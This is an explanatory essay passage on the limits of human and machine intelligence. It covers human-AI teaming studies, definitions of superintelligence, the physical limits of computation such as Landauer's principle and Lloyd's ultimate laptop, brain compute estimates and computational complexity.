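The physicist David Deutsch makes a more ambitious argument that no machine could understand something people could not. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could run any program, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch goes further and argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could explain. If an idea takes too many steps or too much memory for a brain, he argues, people can use computers to make up the difference. He considers the belief that part of nature would still be beyond them no better than belief in the supernatural.

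The philosopher Colin McGinn takes nearly the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never produce the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys, for example, are closed to electrons. McGinn suspects that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that neither introspection, which reveals only experiences, nor examining the brain, which reveals only tissue, leads to the property that connects them. He doesn't think this property is magical, and a differently built mind might understand it easily.

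Walker's *The rise of God-like beings* uses the term "noetic skepticism" for the idea that biology limits which important truths a species can grasp, and traces this idea to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Walker suggests that people might get past such limits by enhancing their biology.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected to McGinn that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't understand questions about them. People do understand the question about consciousness. This is a reasonable point in favor of Deutsch, but it applies only to questions that somebody has managed to ask.

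Deutsch's argument has its own gap, because a person can run a program without understanding what it produces. A language model with 175 billion connections needs about two arithmetic operations per connection to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 11,000 years to work out that token by hand. If the model were writing in Chinese, the person could finish the calculation without understanding any of the text.

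Deutsch could answer that the explanation is usually much shorter than the calculation. In 2016 three computer scientists settled a problem about Pythagorean triples, sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, with a 200-terabyte computer proof. Reading it at the speed of ordinary prose would take roughly a quarter of a million years. Yet a mathematician can learn fairly quickly how the program worked and why its output settles the question. It is less clear whether that counts as understanding why the result is true, and Deutsch's claim depends on cases like this.

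Deutsch claims that a person and a machine differ only in speed and memory. Even if he is right, people could fall hopelessly far behind, because a difference in speed can be as large as 11,000 years per token. Being able to find a scientific result or a military plan eventually is little help if a rival machine finds it in an afternoon. If McGinn is right, the gap could be worse, because a machine might have ideas that its users could never check, however much time and help they had.

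### What groups add

Most of the extra time and memory that people use comes from other people. Writing preserves what one person learned for others to use after that person dies, and scientists check one another's results. People also produce more by dividing the work. In Adam Smith's 1776 example, ten workers who each did a few steps of pin-making made about 48,000 pins a day, though none of them could have made 20 alone. Output per worker rose at least 240-fold without any change in the workers' brains.

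Larger groups need more coordination. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so ten people form 45 pairs and 10,000 people form about 50 million. A growing brain has the same problem with its wiring. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed.

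A hierarchy makes most of those conversations unnecessary. If every manager has ten subordinates, a message from the top reaches 10,000 people at the bottom in four steps. But at each step a person has to take in the message and pass it on at the speed of speech, and details get lost.

Science has a similar problem on a larger scale. The sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this finding to argue that AI research may not speed up as much as its output suggests. The finding is also evidence against the idea that human institutions can keep up with machines simply by growing.

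Some problems can't be divided well among many people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who discussed their moves online and voted on them. They played far better than most of them could have alone, and Kasparov found the game exhausting, but they lost after 62 moves. Choosing a chess move depends on a long line of calculation that somebody has to follow from start to finish, so how far a group can look ahead doesn't grow in proportion to its size.

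### DeepMind's test for superintelligence

Groups and tools make people more capable, so anyone who claims that a machine is "smarter than people" needs to specify which people and which tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that if the tools are unlimited, no machine can qualify, because people could always match it by building a superintelligence and asking it to solve the problem.

Their strict definition of superintelligence avoids this by limiting the human experts to the technology, textbooks and other cultural products of 2010. A machine must beat tens of thousands of these experts, who have ten years for each problem. The group is about the size of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation, and with 30,000 members it would put in 300,000 years of work on each problem. The authors judge that even this would not be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence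 first.

The machine must also be at least ten times faster, so it gets a year at most. It must win on virtually all tasks that people care about, which excludes AlphaFold even though it predicts protein structures well. The human side can use its best individual on tasks where one person does better than a crowd, such as chess. The machine may consist of millions of copies working together.

This test can't be run in practice, because it would require 30,000 experts to work with old laptops for ten years. Problems that a whole field spent a decade on before 2010, such as an old conjecture in mathematics, allow a rough substitute, but they cover only a small part of "virtually all tasks." The test is more useful for showing how much a claim of superintelligence includes. A machine could fail it by a wide margin and still think far better than any single person.

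Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence," under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about equally well alone and together with a large group of people. This may be a much higher bar, since AI could keep making people more capable for a long time. Genewein and colleagues don't adopt this definition, partly because the name could be misleading. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to get results that people find useful and worthwhile.

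### What does the person add to the pair?

The obsolescence definition addresses a question that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim leaves out. If the human side includes people using AI, every improvement in AI also improves the human side. *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore calls the claim "approximately true by construction". The AI Futures Project mocks this kind of reasoning with a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human, because a person standing on top of a train is larger than the train.

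A person who only passes on the machine's answers will do exactly as well as the machine. So a person working with a machine need never do worse than the machine alone, provided the person knows when to defer. The interesting question is how much better the two do together.

In chess, a human partner now adds almost nothing to a computer's play. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* estimates that the human partner stopped being useful around 2013. The highest rating any person has achieved is 2882, while the best engines are above 3600, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Under the standard rating formula, the person would score less than two points in 100 games against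 such an engine, although engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents. A player that much weaker than the engine would find it hard to improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in chess a person can "hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", but they regard chess as unusual.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that chess isn't very unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI pairs generally did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better partner alone. People improved the result when they were better than the AI at the task, but tended to worsen it when the AI was better. Pairs did better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved making a decision.

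In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who used ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so in this study adding a doctor to GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the score.

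Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Working alone, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used those models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for help in their usual way. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from the several a model suggested.

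These studies probably underestimate what a person contributes, because someone had already done part of the doctor's job by examining the patient and deciding which facts to include in the written case. On the other hand, both medical studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Later models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would help the pair, but they also leave the person fewer errors to correct. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the main problem was communication between the person and the model, and a better model would improve only the model's side of it.

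### The slowest part

Even a person who adds something useful can slow down the machine they work with. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, including one hour spent deciding what to do and checking the result. A machine that did everything else instantly would make the job ten times faster, but no better machine could speed it up further while the person still spent that hour.

Checking can easily take longer than that. A model that writes 20 words a second produces text about five times as fast as a person reads it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how AI translated the 500,000-line program in 11 days with one engineer supervising. To read the original once in those 11 days, at the speed of ordinary prose, that engineer would have had to read for about 17 hours a day. An engineer in that position has to rely on automated tests and look closely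 at only a small part of the code.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer auditing, which assesses a system before or during its use, and monitoring, which alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, to having a person approve every decision. They expect that a person in that role would either approve decisions without scrutiny or lose out to something faster and less safe. Whether auditing and monitoring work depends on how hard the output is to check. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, even if no person could have found the proof. Nobody has such a program for a business strategy or a foreign policy, and it may take years to see whether the strategy or policy works.

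Machines might also learn to supervise. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues by induction that if AI does every existing job better than people, it will take those jobs, and if that creates new jobs, such as managing other AIs, it will do those better too. The conclusion follows if AI can do everything better than people, but that premise is most of what the two sides disagree about.

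Narayanan and Kapoor's later statements depend less on what people contribute to the thinking. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they emphasize that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power "are (and should be) external to those systems." An AI can't get around a licensing rule or a cautious hospital board just by improving its own design. This claim is about power, and it could be true even of a machine much more intelligent than any of its users.

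In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself. Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and advised people to build skills that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgment. The talk ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence." The new term is consistent with the 2025 essay, which also counts humans and AI together as superintelligent.

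A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reads the "normal technology" view as predicting that AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is then the wrong word. It questions what work will be left for human brains once machines replace them, since people could still earn a living with their brains when machines replaced muscles. Narayanan's answer is taste and judgment, which assumes that people will remain better at them or that institutions will keep asking for a human opinion. A company that gets the same results faster without human reviewers has a reason to drop them, unless a law or a customer requires it to keep them.

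## How far do the laws of physics let computation go?

The argument from physics is that the brain's constraints are much tighter than the limits physics sets on processing information. Physicists have worked out those limits for heat, speed, memory and signal travel time. The best-known figures are so high that no usable machine could approach them. The limit on heat is much lower and more relevant to real computers.

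### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) trace the limit on heat to 1949, when John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in the early 1960s that this is true only of operations that destroy information. Erasing one bit gives off at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (about 300 kelvins), the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

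Erasing information produces heat because the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale. Two different pasts can't lead to exactly the same present. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before. The cell no longer records whether it held a 0 or a 1, so something else must differ between the two cases. That difference ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. An AND gate also erases information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, erases nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for it.

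A computer running on the brain's 20 watts at room temperature could therefore erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. At 3 kelvins the same power would allow a hundred times as many erasures. This doesn't help on Earth, because a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cold saved. A machine in deep space could get rid of its heat at a few kelvins without a refrigerator, but cold surfaces radiate very slowly.

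Landauer's principle doesn't limit how much a computer can work out. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) illustrates this with an example suggested by the philosopher David Wallace. If a number is the product of two primes, no other pair of primes gives the same product, so replacing the number with its factors destroys no information. Finding those factors can still take an enormous amount of arithmetic.

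### Energy and speed

The usual limit on computing speed comes from quantum mechanics. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that an isolated system needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from its starting state. *h* is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds), and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

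The proof takes only a few lines. A changing quantum state is a mixture of components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinct from the original only when the components are so far out of step that its overlap with the original is zero. A trigonometric inequality shows that this takes at least *h*/4*E*. A system can therefore flip back and forth between two states at up to 4*E*/*h* times a second, but it can pass through a long series of different states only half as fast. At that slower rate, adding a joule of energy to a computer adds at most 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a second.

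An older limit on how fast a quantum system can change depends on how widely its energy is spread around the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined it with the newer limit, which depends on the average energy itself, and showed that no tighter limit in terms of these two quantities is possible.

The mathematician and biologist Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He argued that a mass *m* can process at most *mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h* bits a second, where *c* is the speed of light, or 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for a kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, and he was considering the energy needed to send a bit, not to compute with one. His figure was still close to Margolus and Levitin's fastest rate, which is exactly four times higher if all of a mass's energy, *mc*<sup>2</sup>,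 goes into computing.

Neither formula is quite a speed limit on computation. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system that carries out any number of logical steps while passing through only about three fully distinct states. The system's internal clock is spread over many steps at once, so each step changes the whole state only slightly, yet the steps still happen in the right order. The drawback is that longer computations need a larger system, because the clock needs an extra quantum bit for every step. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that deriving a real limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. Ordinary computers, however, move to a distinct state with every operation, so Margolus and Levitin's limit still applies to them.

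### Memory and distance

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how densely information can be packed. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is *h*/2π. For a kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere, counting all its mass as energy, the limit is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The bound doesn't provide a way to write or read the bits, and ordinary matter holds far fewer.

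Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10<sup>−27</sup> meters and hold 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or about five petabytes, which is less than many data centers store today. Compressing a computer reduces how much it can hold, because the bound shrinks with the radius.

Compression shortens the distance that signals have to travel, and nothing can travel faster than light. During one clock tick of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, light travels only 16 centimeters. A computer can be larger than that, but its parts have to work for many ticks without receiving signals from one another.

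The same limit applies to a fast mind. The brain's fastest axons carry a signal across the cortex in one to five milliseconds. Suppose a machine thought 10,000 times faster, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares give, and its parts had to communicate as closely as the parts of a brain. A signal would have to cross it in 0.1 to 0.5 microseconds, so it could be at most 30 to 150 meters wide. A machine whose parts needed less communication could be larger, but it would be more like an organization than a single mind and would have some of an organization's coordination problems.

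### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied these limits to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. If all its mass were converted to energy and used for logic operations, the laptop would perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second and hold about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. That storage capacity is far below the Bekenstein bound because Lloyd calculated how much information hot radiation can hold in a liter of space.

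The laptop's temperature would be almost 600 million kelvins. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion and says "packaging issues alone" make the limit unlikely to be reached.

Even if someone could contain the fireball, errors would be a problem. Every computer makes them, and correcting one means erasing information, which produces heat that can leave only through the computer's surface. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. At that rate it would take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about the power output of the Sun.

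Lloyd also describes a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about 10<sup>25</sup> bits and could flip each one 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, for a total of 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. It would not be a fireball, but if one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors at room temperature would give off at least three gigawatts of heat, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. It would also need an enormous number of parallel connections to move data in and out, because reading even 10<sup>23</sup> bits once at a trillion bits a second would take about 3,000 years.

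By comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.8 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip makes about 10<sup>19</sup> switches a second. The chip and its mounting weigh very roughly a kilogram, so present hardware is about 10<sup>21</sup> times slower than Lloyd's ordinary matter and more than 10<sup>31</sup> times slower than the ultimate laptop.

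Unless engineers can avoid erasing bits, those 31 orders of magnitude overstate the room for improvement, because heat will limit computers long before the quantum limit on speed does. A kilogram of hardware that gave off one kilowatt at room temperature could erase about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits a second, only four or five orders of magnitude above the H100's rate of switching.

### Brains and chips on the same scale

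Carlsmith's 2020 report, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, is the most thorough attempt to estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a second would be enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software. The main estimate starts from the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second.

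Another method assumes that image-recognition software does part of what the visual cortex does, and scales up the software's computing needs to the whole brain. Carlsmith got 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> this way, but trusted the result less because nobody knows how much of the visual cortex is used to recognize images. That may even be the wrong question, since the software's work may not match any particular fraction of the cortex.

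Overall, Carlsmith thought that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> is less than 10%. These estimates could be too low if single neurons do a lot of computing in their branches. In one study, imitating a detailed model of one neuron took about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP a second, which would mean 10<sup>21</sup> for the whole brain. But that figure may depend more on the software used to imitate the neuron than on the neuron itself.

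An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule. Carlsmith's central estimate and Erdil's both imply that the brain is about 35 times as efficient, but Carlsmith's range allows for anything from a third as efficient as the chip to 3,500 times as efficient.

These figures can't be compared directly with Landauer's 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second, because a FLOP and an erasure are different units. Multiplying two *n*-bit numbers erases about 8*n*<sup>2</sup> bits in the most efficient of the standard circuit designs that Carlsmith cites, or about 2,000 bits for 16-bit numbers. Twenty watts would therefore allow about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> multiplications a second.

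The conversion is even less certain for a brain, which doesn't multiply 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith's figures estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain, but the brain itself might use many more erasures or far fewer. The brain probably operates far above Landauer's minimum, since a single spike in the cortex uses roughly 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> times *kT*. Cells come much closer when they assemble proteins, using only about ten times the minimum.

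### How much better can silicon get?

An H100 uses about 240 million times as much energy for each 16-bit operation as Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The operation erases about 2,000 bits, so the chip uses about 100,000 times the minimum for the whole operation. Ordinary silicon can't close this whole gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of it engineers could close with the present kind of chip.

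One analysis covers the two main ways that a chip loses energy. Each time a transistor switches, it loses at least 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that used less would often be flipped by random heat. A 4-bit operation requires transistors to switch between 30 and 3,000 times, depending on how much extra circuitry controls the arithmetic. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between transistors, in an amount that depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. Shrinking transistors reduces the energy used for switching more than the energy used for the wires, which probably already account for most of the total. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, but below about 0.1 volts the difference between on and off becomes too small to be reliable.

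Combining these ranges, Ho and colleagues made a best guess of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. They convert this to 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times is plausible. Efficiency had been doubling roughly every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would achieve the remaining 200-fold gain in about two decades.

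On 20 watts, the best possible silicon chip would perform about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, six times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain. If that estimate is right, silicon could become more energy-efficient than the brain, but the brain would still be ahead if the top of Carlsmith's range is correct. Since the central estimate is only a guess, the safest conclusion is that the brain's energy efficiency is surprisingly close to the limit for silicon.

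The limit on efficiency also sets a minimum price for computation, because customers would still have to pay for electricity even if chips became almost free. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost only about $3,000. A different technology could get around the silicon limit. Ho and colleagues leave out several candidates, including analog circuits, optical connections, chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, and reversible computing. Of these, only reversible computing could avoid Landauer's minimum.

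### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer never throws information away, so anyone who knows its output and its program can work back to the input. It can be built from Toffoli gates, each of which takes in three bits and puts out three. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, the Toffoli gate also keeps the inputs, so it loses no information.

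A long calculation would soon fill the memory with leftover bits. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, found a way to avoid this in 1973. The computer runs the program forward, copies the answer to a blank part of the memory, and then runs the program backward, which returns the leftover bits to their original state. This takes more time and memory, but experts Carlsmith consulted thought the increase was manageable.

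The hardware is much more difficult. An ordinary chip charges a transistor quickly and then dumps the charge, losing nearly all the energy as heat. A reversible chip has to move the charge gradually and recover it afterward. Slower switching loses less energy, so a chip that saves a lot of energy does less work each second, and its owner needs more chips to do the same work. At 2023 prices, when an H100 cost ten times as much as its electricity, the extra chips would have cost far more than the electricity they saved. Reversible chips become more attractive as chips get cheaper and power gets scarcer.

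By 2000, when Lloyd wrote, engineers had built reversible circuits that used less energy than conventional ones. Progress since then has been slow. Michael Frank, who has spent much of his career on the subject, has said that useful reversible hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as "chiseling stone tablets." He later joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that set out in 2025 to make test chips that recover part of their energy. The chips that run AI in 2026 are still irreversible. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor loses about 10<sup>−16</sup> joules per operation, tens of thousands of times *kT*.

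Reversible computing would still use energy. Reilly and Lloyd point out that every real device makes errors, and that correcting them requires a steady supply of blank bits. The computer must erase those bits afterward or keep accumulating them. The minimum energy use therefore grows with the length of the computation and the error rate. With very few errors, it could still be far below that of ordinary logic. Nobody knows how low it could be in a practical machine.

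### From a data center to a star

A machine can compute faster by using more power as well as by becoming more efficient. The table shows how many 16-bit operations a second different amounts of power would support at the efficiency of an H100, at the silicon limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, and at Landauer's minimum with 2,000 erasures per operation. It leaves out the energy needed for cooling. The last column gives the time light takes to get from one side to the other, or halfway around the surface for the Earth.

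| Power supply | H100 efficiency | Best ordinary silicon | Landauer's minimum | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's 20 watts | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.5 nanoseconds |
| A one-gigawatt data center, 1 km wide | 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 microseconds |
| 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 67 milliseconds |
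| All the Sun's output, collected at Earth's distance | 5 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>41</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 17 minutes |

The planetary row follows *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI. To limit computing to what the Earth could support without overheating, *GATE* assumes the best possible silicon running on 1% of the planet's solar energy. This gives 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP a year at 4-bit precision, which is close to the table's figure after adjusting for precision. The 1% is a judgment about what the environment could bear, not a law of physics, and is about 90 times as much energy as humanity uses now. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the planet could then run about 60,000 brains' worth of computing for every person alive.

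Better chips account for a small part of the range in the table. A star-powered computer at Landauer's minimum would do almost 23 orders of magnitude more computation than a one-gigawatt data center full of H100s. Nearly 18 of those orders come from using more power, and only five from using it more efficiently. The power is available, but people or machines would need industrial capacity and time to build the collectors.

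Larger machines also take longer to coordinate. A planet-sized mind that had to consult its farthest parts before each decision could make about seven decisions a second if its signals traveled at the speed of light, and fewer through real cables. A mind spread around the Sun would wait more than half an hour for a reply from the other side. To think quickly, either mind would have to divide its work among many smaller ones, which could each be extremely fast.

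The physical limits leave more than enough room for Carlsmith's and Bostrom's arguments, which require only that the headroom above the human brain be large. A single data center already has a million times the brain's estimated computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that machines could get near the physical limits in every respect is much harder to defend. A computer at the limits of speed and memory would be a fireball or a black hole, and getting near the limits on energy use would require a kind of computer that nobody has yet made practical.

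### Why compute is not intelligence

A computer can have more computing power than a brain without being able to think. When Carlsmith's report came out in 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which had cost about a billion dollars, could do about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second, above the report's main range for the brain. It still couldn't have done a competent office worker's job, because nobody had the software for that.

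Developing software can take far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture, but it took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. A machine also needs enough memory and has to move data quickly, or its arithmetic units will sit idle. A neuroscientist who simulated a brain-sized network couldn't store the strengths of all its connections, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate them at every step.

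The number of operations a task takes also depends heavily on the method. A person who multiplies two ten-digit numbers mentally uses billions of neurons for several minutes to do what a chip does in a single operation. Conversely, a badly designed program can use a data center to do something a child finds easy. Carlsmith's estimates show only that some amount of computing would probably be enough with the right program, not that a program using a thousand times as much would be more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider the amount of future computing fairly predictable, but think it is much harder to predict what abilities it will produce.

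For some problems, no amount of computing power would make up for a poor method. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations since the universe began. A computer that had to try every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices would need more operations than that.

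## Are there limits that no physics could lift?

Even with unlimited energy and perfect chips, a machine couldn't do everything, because some limits come from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence, and the argument from physics considers only the first:

| Kind of limit | What it means for a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals can't outrun light, and erasing information costs energy |
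| Real time | Experiments on bodies, economies or the weather take as long as they take, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems may take more steps than any real computer could perform |
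| Logic | No program can answer certain questions, however long it runs |

Because of these limits, they expect a superintelligence to be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, but they admit that the list is hard to apply, since no one can tell from it whether such a machine could cure aging or simulate a whole human brain. The limits of complexity and logic apply to anything that works by following a program, whatever its hardware.

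### Questions no program can answer

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine which will happen in every case. If somebody had written a program *H* that could read any program, along with its input, and correctly report whether it would stop, a programmer could use *H* to write another program, *D*. *D* reads a program's text and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input. If *H* reports that it would stop, *D* runs forever. Otherwise, *D* stops. When *D* is given its own text, whatever *H* reports about *D* is wrong, so *H* can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or energy, so a better computer wouldn't help.

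Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that mathematical proof has a similar limit, known as incompleteness. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statements unprovable. A version of this follows from Turing's result. Suppose such a set of axioms proved only true statements, including every true statement of the form "this program never stops." A computer could then run any program while listing every possible proof. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

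Unprovable statements can be fairly concrete. In 2016 the computer scientists Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a simple machine with 7,910 internal states that presumably runs forever, although the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't prove that it does. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms that prove it, but it would need a reason to trust them.

The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without any new input, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. In practice, the obstacle is the number of steps, which with only 400 bits of memory could exceed Lloyd's limit of 10<sup>120</sup> operations for the whole history of the universe.

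### What a million times more compute adds

Suppose a planner has to choose which projects to fund, and the only method is to try every combination. Each added project doubles the number of combinations. A million is about 2<sup>20</sup>, so a million times more compute lets the planner consider only about 20 more projects in the same time.

A one-gigawatt data center full of H100 chips performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If testing a combination took one operation, the data center could test every combination of 94 projects in a year. A computer that used the Sun's entire output at Landauer's minimum, erasing 2,000 bits per operation, could do the same for about 170 projects.

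A better method can help more than a star. In a well-studied problem called 3-SAT, the task is to find out whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition mentions three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." Trying every combination for *n* variables takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, but by 2011 computer scientists had a method that needs only about 1.31<sup>*n*</sup>, apart from factors that grow more slowly. With that method, the data center could handle about 240 variables in a year, even in the worst case.

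Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. Giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and most progress has come from searching more cleverly. But the better method for 3-SAT still takes exponential time, so a million times more compute lets it solve problems with only about 50 more variables.

### P, NP and a hypothesis that turned out to be false

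Nobody has proved that 3-SAT has to be this hard. Computer scientists call a problem easy, or "in P," if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. If P equals NP, every problem that is easy to check is also easy to solve. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

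Finding mathematical proofs is also in NP, as long as the proofs must be in a formal language and below a given length. A machine with a truly fast method for NP problems could find such a proof almost as easily as it checks one. If P doesn't equal NP, no machine will ever have a method that is fast in every case.

Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971. It was still unsettled in late November 2026, though most computer scientists believed that the two differ. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) explains that three proven barriers rule out whole families of possible proofs. Even a proof that P equals NP might have no practical use, because a method that takes *n*<sup>1000</sup> steps counts as easy but is too slow to run.

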